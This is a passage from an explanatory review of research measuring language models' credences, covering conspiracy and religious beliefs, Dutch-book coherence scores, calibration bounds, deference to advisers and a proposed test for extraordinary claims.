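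On its own, this rule would also let people turn down many sensible bets. Tarsney argues that it becomes stricter for anyone who cares about the total value in the world, because such a person is already very unsure how much value there is, and that uncertainty makes many bets with a higher expected value dominate their alternatives. It is much harder for a bet to do so if it depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. The rule allows people either to pay the mugger or to refuse, which matches Tarsney's intuition.

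Someone who rejects magic still faces the same problem when choosing between a charitable project with a tiny chance of protecting a vast future and one that will probably help people now. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* constructs a version of Pascal's mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences.

Pascal's mugging would be much easier to carry out on a program that rounds its credences up. If the program maximizes expected value and its lowest credence above zero is 1%, a stranger only has to promise slightly more than 100 times what he asks for.

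### What models say about conspiracies

In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) gave 126 statements from four questionnaires that psychologists use to measure conspiratorial thinking to the language models Gemma 3 27B (with and without safeguards), Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 24B. The models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), with 3 for neither.

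The models agreed moderately that the truth is hidden from the public (average 3.8) and that nothing is a coincidence (3.4). They tended to reject claims about UFOs and aliens (2.2). Qwen was the most sceptical, and the Gemma model without safeguards agreed most strongly.

These averages do not show that the models believe extraordinary things. Some of the statements about hidden truth are mild, and people agree with them too. Corso and colleagues compared the models' scores with answers from an earlier survey of people, converted to the same scale:

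| Statement (shortened) | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Many very important things happen that the public never hears about | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Politicians usually hide the true motives for their decisions | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Secret organizations greatly influence political decisions | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Government agencies closely monitor all citizens | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Events that seem unconnected are often the result of secret activities | 2.9 | 3.8 |

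Only the last statement drew much more agreement from the models than from people. The models' scores are identical for statements on the same theme, so the scores may be theme averages, which would make the comparison rough.

The prompt also told the models to "predict an answer" to each item. A model could take this as a request to guess how a typical respondent would reply, and its score would reflect what it has learned about people rather than its own credence. The effect of personas supports this reading. When the researchers described a survey participant's age, sex, race, wealth and politics, the answers moved towards 3. They moved most where the models had disagreed with the claims, so average agreement with conspiracy claims rose. This shift is reasonable if the models were predicting a stranger's answers, since a stranger may well believe in UFOs.

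Adding a list of conspiratorial beliefs to the prompt raised the average above 4.5 on all five conspiracy themes, while the unrelated control questions hardly changed. This shows how easily a model adopts a point of view when asked. The experiments with historical personas showed that a prompt can have this effect without much changing how the model represents the claims internally.

In November 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues posed as a casually curious user and asked seven chatbot versions about nine conspiracy theories. Some questions were neutral, and others, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", assumed the theory was true. The safeguards differed markedly between chatbots and between theories. The researchers judged that companies had focused most on racist theories and those about national traumas such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. If so, how firmly a chatbot denies a theory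 may depend more on how offensive the theory is than on how improbable it is. The chatbots are now two years old, and later versions may behave differently.

### Gods, spirits and profound-sounding nonsense

Models that answer as themselves give religious claims low but not negligible ratings. In Guan's experiments, six models rated their confidence in religious beliefs at 2.1 to 3.4 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.5 to 6.1 for scientific beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated real religious statements that nobody in the prompt endorsed at 27 to 45, but claims about the village's spirits at 7 or lower.

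Nobody can check claims about God or about the spirits of an invented village, so something else must explain the gap in their ratings. Billions of people believe in a god, while nobody believes in the invented spirits, and this could affect both the training text and how cautiously developers teach models to speak. Guan suggests that post-training may teach models to treat religion respectfully, though the models rate religious claims too low to be refusing to doubt religion in general. When a villager endorsed claims about God and the afterlife, DeepSeek-V3 rated the claims 31.5 points higher if he was the better river forecaster. This was a clear mistake, because skill with rivers is no evidence about the afterlife.

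Post-training seems to lower belief in unseen purposes. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models a questionnaire that includes the statement "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose". The statement is part of a scale measuring how much a respondent sees the world as alive and intentional. The models scored further below people on this scale than on any other. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range, while its post-trained version scored well below it. Because they had only one such pair, the researchers could not tell which part of post-training was responsible.

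The models also answered 42 questions with fixed options. One of their largest disagreements was over whether prayer, ritual or magic can bring about change in the world. After 60 messages of open-ended conversation with a copy of itself, a model was typically less inclined to explain things by mechanisms and more inclined to call nature conscious, even though no new evidence about nature had come up.

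Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, traced part of the effect to safety training. In three small open models, they removed the direction in the activations that leads a model to refuse harmful requests. They then tried adding a direction linked to claims of being conscious:

| | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added |
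|---|---|---|---|
| Supernatural beliefs (0 to 3) | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.11 |
| Belief in God (1 to 6) | 4.58 | 4.81 | 5.01 |
| Life after death (−1 for no, +1 for yes) | −0.73 | −0.07 | +0.53 |

People averaged +0.61 on life after death, so both changes moved the models' answers closer to people's. That doesn't make the answers better credences, since a popular belief can be false. The direction of the change is more certain than the starting level, because the unmodified models were close to neutral in a separate analysis of the question about God.

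Guan's follow-up casts doubt on the link with consciousness. Guan used the examples from which Kim and colleagues had derived their consciousness direction to build a similar direction for two other small models. Adding it made the models more likely to say that they had feelings, but it also made them more likely, by almost the same amount, to say that they held a passport or a driving licence. In one of the models, it raised credence in natural explanations by 22 points and in spiritual explanations by 38. At least in these two models, the direction may largely increase the tendency to say yes.

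Profound-sounding nonsense is a different case, because a sentence without a clear meaning makes no claim that could be true. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) compared ratings by GPT-4 and several smaller models with those of 198 people, and found that the models tended to rate statements as more profound than they were. In Guan's newer test, Qwen and Llama, answering as themselves, always gave vague New Age sentences the lowest possible credibility rating when the sentences were attributed to a scientist, but 4 to 7 out of 7 when they were attributed to a spiritual leader. A better answer would be that the sentence is too vague to judge, whoever wrote it.

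Nobody seems to have systematically measured what probability models assign to the whole universe being a simulation. Gemini 3 assigned a probability of over 99% to being in a simulated environment, but that claim was about its own situation, which a developer can check.

### Refusals, "this cannot be known" and 50%

Many models avoid taking a side on such questions. Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* (2026) describes an evaluation of 14 leading models on religious topics. Agnosticism is a position about what people can know, and an agnostic may think God's existence is likely, unlikely or anything in between.

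A model that replies "this cannot be known" is describing the state of the evidence. Nobody knows whether Russell's teapot exists, yet almost everybody gives it a credence near zero. A researcher who records the reply as 50% is therefore attributing to the model a credence it never expressed.

A refusal reveals even less about a model's credences. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 their 42 questions, it answered all of them, but after a long conversation with a copy of itself, it declined all 42. In one refusal, it objected to taking a definite stance on contested questions after a conversation that had stressed its own uncertainty. The refusals show that its willingness to answer changed, but not whether its credences did, so the assent definition leaves refusals out of the calculation.

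Some test instructions conflate having no idea how likely something is with judging its probability to be 50%. For example, the prompt in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) defines a probability of 0.5 as "maximally uncertain or evenly balanced". A person can answer 50% because they are quite sure that a coin is fair, or because they have no idea how to estimate the chance of something.

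When no evidence favours a claim or its denial, the credence that comes from treating the possibilities equally depends on how someone divides them up. Dividing them into the claim and its denial gives a default of 50%, which seems neutral. But the chair might contain a single undetectable ghost, a single angel, a single demon or nothing, and if these exclude one another, they can't all have a credence of 50%. Even when claims don't exclude one another, someone who gave 50% to each of 20 unrelated undetectable beings would have to be almost certain that at least one exists, since the chance that none does would be about one in a million.

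A default of 50% would also reward people for making their claims untestable. The owner of the attic could raise the probability assigned to his ghost from 0.1% to 50% by adding that no instrument will ever detect it.

A low credence is a better starting point for a detailed claim that nothing supports, because the claim is one of a great many that someone could have invented. An informative answer would give that credence and add that no observation could change it. If a single figure would be too precise, a model could give a range, such as one in a million to one in a thousand.

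Sometimes 50% is the right probability for a claim that nobody can ever check, such as the claim that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died. Even and odd numbers are equally common, and nothing about Caesar favours either. The same reasoning doesn't justify giving 50% to the claim that a chair has a spirit in it, because the two possibilities aren't balanced in that way.

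## Scoring credences without an answer key

Nobody can look up whether a chair contains an undetectable spirit, or what a user saw last night on a country road. Researchers can still find fault with a model's credences in such claims, because credences have to be consistent with one another. Researchers can also write questions in which the right credence follows from numbers in the prompt.

### Bets that cannot lose

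Someone with a credence of 0.02 in a claim should be willing to buy or sell, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that a person's credences in a finite set of claims obey the laws of probability if and only if no combination of bets at such prices guarantees that person a loss. A combination that does guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book.

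Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the claim that a house is haunted and 0.90 to the claim that it is not. An opponent buys a bet on each claim at those prices, for 0.92 in total. Each bet pays 1 if its claim is true. Exactly one claim is true, so the opponent gains 0.08 whether or not the house is haunted.

Suppose the model gives 0.02 to the claim that the house is haunted and 0.05 to the claim that it is haunted by a drowned sailor. The opponent buys a ticket on the first claim from the model for 0.02 and sells the model a ticket on the second for 0.05, which puts him 0.03 ahead. If there is no ghost, neither ticket pays. If the ghost is the sailor, he collects 1 and owes 1. If it is some other ghost, he collects 1 and owes nothing. He therefore gains at least 0.03 whether or not the house is haunted, so we can work out his minimum gain without investigating it.

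Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes turning the theorem into a score for language models. With p for the stated credences and b for the opponent's stakes (negative when he sells a ticket), the score is his largest guaranteed profit per unit staked:

score = max over stakes b of [min over possible outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (tᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here tᵢ is 1 if claim i is true in that outcome and 0 if it is false. Each of the two bets above uses two tickets, so the scores are 0.04 and 0.015. The score also measures how far the credences are from being coherent. In the first example, the smallest change that makes them coherent is to raise both by 0.04.

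A score of zero means the answers fit some set of probabilities, so no other test of the same answers could show that they break the laws of probability. Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions, because its answers as a believer need not agree with its answers as a skeptic.

### How coherent models are

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this score on 15 models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They showed each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They asked 14 such questions about each stock, all logically related, each in a separate session.

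The average score ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers coherent would, on average, have to move at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.91.

GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it was given all 14 questions at once. A test that puts a claim and its denial in the same prompt may therefore show only that a model can make the two probabilities add up to 100%. Users usually ask about one claim at a time, so testing each claim in a separate session is more realistic.

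When Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," the same model's answers became less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. The largest effects came from remarks in which the user expressed optimism about the stock, or admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Chance explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

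The researchers also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead. Nobody can grade those forecasts yet, but the researchers could still calculate their coherence scores, which averaged between 0.007 and 0.008. None of the events was extraordinary, however. Even the least likely single-day ranges were ones that a stock's return falls into every week or two.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers with a probability instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B on short texts and medical abstracts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's sum was off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's was off by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its tokens. In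 the token readings, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its denial in 196 of 480 cases.

Jev had the opposite fault. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, so it gave too much probability to whichever label the question named. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found similar suggestibility with questions about birth years.

### Coherence and accuracy

The correlation between coherence and accuracy depends on the kind of coherence. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to forecasts by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most informative check concerned conditional probabilities:

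P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

On questions from forecasting websites, the size of a forecaster's violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with its Brier score, so forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be less accurate. On questions written from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. Checking whether the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1 was a much less reliable guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

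Some checks are easy to pass without any insight. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the checks on denials and reworded questions. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. A model that answers 50% on every claim it can't test would get the same results.

Paleka and colleagues found that making a model's forecasts more coherent did not reliably make them more accurate. They built a program that put several related questions to GPT-4o mini and adjusted the answers until they were consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks it had used, but not reliably better on other checks. Coherence and accuracy may be correlated across models mainly because stronger models are better at both.

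A model's credences can be coherent but wildly wrong. If a model gives 0.9 to the existence of Russell's teapot and 0.1 to its nonexistence, no opponent can guarantee a profit by betting against it. Asking more questions helps a little, because the same model might give only 0.001 to the claim that a china object has ever orbited the Sun, which conflicts with its 0.9 for the teapot. But a model that also believed, to consistent degrees, that someone had launched the teapot and covered up the launch would pass every coherence test.

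### Bounds on calibration

Measuring calibration normally requires knowing which claims were true. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows that a model's incoherent answers can sometimes prove it is badly calibrated even without that knowledge.

Suppose a model judges a thousand claims and, separately, their denials. It gives the claims 0.02 on average and the denials 0.90. Let f be the unknown share of the claims that are true, so that a share 1 − f of the denials are true. The two average errors add up to:

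|0.02 − f| + |0.90 − (1 − f)| ≥ 0.08

This holds for every value of f. Averaged over the two kinds of question, the calibration error is at least 0.04, regardless of which claims are true. Kato calls this kind of lower bound a certificate. Kato then computed seven certificates in tests of four predictors on two public data sets, including Jev. All seven were above zero, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194.

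A certificate of zero means only that good calibration has not been refuted, because a coherent model may still be badly calibrated. An incoherent pair of answers doesn't always reveal poor calibration either. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and a model gives 1 to every true claim, 0 to every false one and 0.5 to every denial. Its credences in a claim and its denial then add up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1. Yet the model is perfectly calibrated on the claims and on the denials, half of which are true.

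### Sure losses on tiny probabilities

These scores have the same weakness with extraordinary claims as the ordinary calibration error. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of one in a million and its denial 99%. The second answer implies a 1% credence in the claim, which is 10,000 times the first. Yet a bettor exploiting this inconsistency could guarantee a profit of only about 0.005 per unit staked.

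Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic measure, which is more sensitive near 0 and 1. For a claim with credence x and a denial with credence y, it is:

violation = −2 × ln[√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)]

For credences of 0.02 in a claim and 0.90 in its negation, this measure gives 0.033. For 0.50 and 0.42, which also add up to 0.92, it gives 0.006. The researchers count a check as failed only at 0.01 or above, so a model that gives a claim a one-in-a-million chance and its negation 99% just passes, with a score of 0.0099. The 99% implies a 1% chance that the claim is true, which is 10,000 times the credence the model gave it.

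A long list of mutually exclusive claims is a better way to expose credences that are too high. A researcher could ask, in separate sessions, whether an attic contains exactly one ghost, that of a person who died in 1801, then in 1802, and so on up to 2000. At most one of these 200 claims can be true. If the model gives each claim 1%, the smallest figure it normally uses, an opponent can sell it a ticket on each for 0.01 that pays 1 if the claim is true. The opponent then collects 2 and owes at most 1. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which 2.4 million answers from Jev came in steps of 0.01 and never reached 0, so Jev would probably fail this test.

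Nobody needs to know whether ghosts exist to use the list. However, it can't detect a credence that is too low, so a model that always answers 0 would pass.

### Sources of known accuracy

A different kind of test supplies the numbers that Bayes' rule needs. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and a model gives 0.90 to answer A and 0.02 to answer B. The other eight share the remaining 0.08. A source that is right with probability p then names B. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, the new odds of B against A are:

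(0.02 / 0.90) × p / [(1 − p) / 9] = 0.2 × p / (1 − p)

| Accuracy of the source | Correct credence in A | Correct credence in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 90% | 2% |
| 60% | 72% | 22% |
| 90% | 35% | 62% |
| 99% | 5% | 95% |

If the source is 90% accurate, the odds favour B by 1.8 to 1, so the model should change its answer even if A is right. At 60% accuracy, the odds favour A by more than 3 to 1. A and B are equally likely at about 83%. Some deference is therefore correct, and a study that counts every switch to a wrong answer as a fault will penalize good reasoning. Researchers need both the source's accuracy and the model's credences before the source spoke to tell good deference from bad.

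They also need to know which wrong answers the source tends to give. If B is a common misconception that the source names every time it errs, the factor of 9 disappears, and a source with 90% accuracy leaves A ahead by 5 to 1. Real sources would probably favour the plausible wrong options that Shapira and colleagues chose, so the right amount of deference in those tests was lower than the table suggests.

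An extraordinary answer needs a far more reliable source. If the model gives B a probability of one in a million instead of 0.02, B overtakes A only if the source is wrong no more than about once in 100,000 times.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested models against this kind of calculation. A model chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice attributed to a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers measured the first model's confidence from its token probabilities, after adjusting them to match its actual accuracy.

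With only two options, the rule is simple. A model should accept opposing advice if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, and otherwise keep its answer. Gemma 3 12B gave in far too easily when it could not see its first answer:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence above which the model should keep its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 50% | 77% |
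| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only about 10% too far. Excessive trust in advisers would not by itself explain this difference.

Gemma changed its mind in response to opposing advice 39% of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 21 points even when the adviser offered no opinion. Treating its own earlier answer as new evidence is a clear error. The results also give some support to the idea that chatbots in long conversations are swayed by their own earlier agreement, though the questions here were about geography and the conversations had only two turns.

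### Models that can do the arithmetic

Newer models can do these calculations well if they have time to reason. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces ProteinWorld, an environment in which a program generates classes of protein, the properties of each class and experiments that measure those properties. A model starts with given probabilities for the classes, chooses experiments and revises its probabilities after each result. The program specifies every probability involved, so the researchers can compute the correct answer at each step.

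The models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Recent models computed the correct probabilities exactly when they could reason first, and they stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also write and run code, they came close to the right answer even in worlds with no exact formula.

This performance may not last in long exchanges where nobody lays out the problem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates in strategic games were approximately Bayesian at first but became less so as play continued.

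ProteinWorld also gives the model the frequency of each class and the rate at which each experiment produces each result. Estimating such numbers is the hardest part of judging an extraordinary claim. When a user describes a ghost, the model must estimate both a prior and the rate at which people describe ghosts that were not there. It could do this badly even if it were perfect at ProteinWorld.

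### Good, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

When nobody can compute the right size for an update, researchers can still test its direction. *From Evidence to Belief* did this with quiz questions and two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers took a correct explanation of each answer and altered it in various ways. *From Evidence to Belief* gives these results for GPT-4o on 200 science questions:

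| Text added to the question | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct explanation plus false sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| False explanation | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Explanation of a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

The model used correct explanations well and mostly ignored false sentences mixed in with them. The last row shows the clearest error. An explanation of a different question has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have affected the model's confidence, but it lowered that confidence slightly more than a false explanation did. Text from an entirely different field had less effect.

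On arithmetic problems, false explanations raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The researchers recorded confidence in whatever answer the model gave, so the rise may not mean that it grew more confident in an answer after seeing evidence against it. The false explanation may have led it to a new answer that the explanation supported. A better test would choose one claim in advance and ask for the model's credence in that claim each time.

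The researchers also compared strong and weak versions of correct evidence, such as an authoritative source and an anonymous post. Stronger evidence generally raised the models' stated confidence but did not always improve their accuracy. Models were sometimes less accurate with authoritative sources than with anonymous ones.

### Updates that can be predicted

A rational credence is already the average of the credences that might follow it, so updates in a predictable direction are a sign of error. Researchers can look for such updates without knowing whether the claim is true.

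He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this while models reasoned about forecasts, opinions from an online debating forum and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated the credence it expressed at each stage. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

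change in credence = M × earlier credence + constant + error

M should be zero. A positive M means that models tend to become surer of whatever they already favoured, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. When a single model reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. With an M of 0.10, a claim at 80% moves up 5 points more per step, on average, than a claim at 30%. Telling models to think critically hardly changed the overall average.

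For forecasts, combinations with a larger M also tended to have worse Brier scores, so M seems to measure something harmful. A positive M does not prove that the reasoning was biased, though, because a model that hedges in its opening sentences and states its real view later will also move its stated credences away from the middle in a predictable way. He et al. tested models from 2024 and 2025 and did not give them new outside evidence.

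The line is of little use for extraordinary claims, because their starting credences are all close to zero. Comparing the average credence before and after a search for evidence would work better. Suppose a model gives 1% to each of many strange reports and then searches for news about them. If the search raises the credence of one report in 50 to 40%, the other 49 should fall to about 0.2%, which keeps the average at 1%. An average that rises to 5% suggests that the model raises its credences too readily, although a large sample would be needed to rule out luck.

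Long conversations allow a simpler version of this test. If a model's credence reliably rises when a user repeats a claim without adding evidence, the model is making a mistake whether or not the claim is true.

### A test for extraordinary claims

No study described so far covers the whole problem, but a single test could combine their methods. It would need claims with known and very different priors, which invented lotteries and registers can supply. The model could answer in odds. For each prior, the test would include reports from the miracle witness and the lottery newspaper in the opening examples, each wrong 1% of the time.

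| Prior | Correct credence after the witness's report | Correct credence after the newspaper's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 99% |

The witness's reports test whether a model believes too easily, and the newspaper's reports test whether it doubts too much. Varying the prior also shows whether a model stops distinguishing between claims once their probability falls below about 1%.

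Invented lotteries can't show how a model treats real news, so the test also needs surprising events, some that happened and some that didn't. The two groups should have been equally improbable beforehand, but the real events and false versions that Slocum and colleagues used often weren't. Prediction markets allow a fairer match. Researchers could collect events that a market gave a 1% chance a month ahead, all dated after the model's knowledge cutoff, and select equal numbers that did and did not occur. Without a search, the model should give both groups about the same low credence. With a search, it should raise its credence in the events that happened and lower it in the others. Researchers could then identify models that contradict everything unusual from their answers on the true events, and gullible models from their answers on the false ones.

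Each claim should then be presented several times, each time with a different source, such as a user, a named agency, a source with a stated record of accuracy, or a pair of sources where one copied the other. Changing only the source shows whether a model weighs testimony or reacts to the content alone. The before-and-after questions that Ashkinaze and colleagues used would suit this test. One of their prompts also tells the model to update more for reliable sources. The main test should leave that instruction out, because including it measures whether a model can weigh sources when reminded to.

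The researchers could reword the claim, ask about its denial, or add an irrelevant remark about a phone battery, none of which should change the model's credence in the claim. They should also repeat the identical prompt, as Li and colleagues did with Jev, because a model's answers vary by chance. If rewording moves the credence much more than repetition does, the credence depends on the phrasing as well as the claim. A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on this part of the test, so it is useful only alongside the varied sources.

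A stated credence may also have no connection with what the model does. Tests of belief depth check this by giving the model a task that depends on the claim. For example, after a report that a country's president has been captured, the model might have to address a letter to the head of state. Questions about related facts serve a similar purpose. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading context reduced its accuracy to 33.8%. Answers held up better when the model also knew related facts. In the reasoning version of the model, accuracy fell by 11 points on the third of questions where it knew the related facts best and by 23 points on the third where it knew them least well, a difference that the 30 identical answers had not revealed.

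A task with costs can even measure credences too small for a model to state reliably. Suppose the model manages a warehouse and receives a report that the entire stock vanished overnight. Sending someone to look costs $10, and ignoring a true report costs $100,000. The model should send someone if its credence is above:

cost of checking / loss from ignoring a true report = 10 / 100,000 = 1 in 10,000

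Researchers can narrow down the credence that a model's choices imply by repeating the question with different losses. This assumes that the model chooses in a way that keeps its expected loss low. Andrews describes a related theorem on choices between risky payoffs, which gives the exact conditions under which such choices fit some set of credences and values. Researchers could check those conditions before interpreting the model's choices.

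Unfalsifiable claims need separate scoring because they have no correct prior to compute and no outcome to check. A scorer can still detect several errors, such as a model changing its credence in an undetectable spirit in response to evidence. Another error is giving 1% to a ghost in the attic but 50% to a ghost in the attic that no instrument can detect. An opponent could buy a ticket from the model for 0.01 that pays 1 if the first claim is true, sell it a similar ticket on the second claim for 0.50, and gain at least 0.49.
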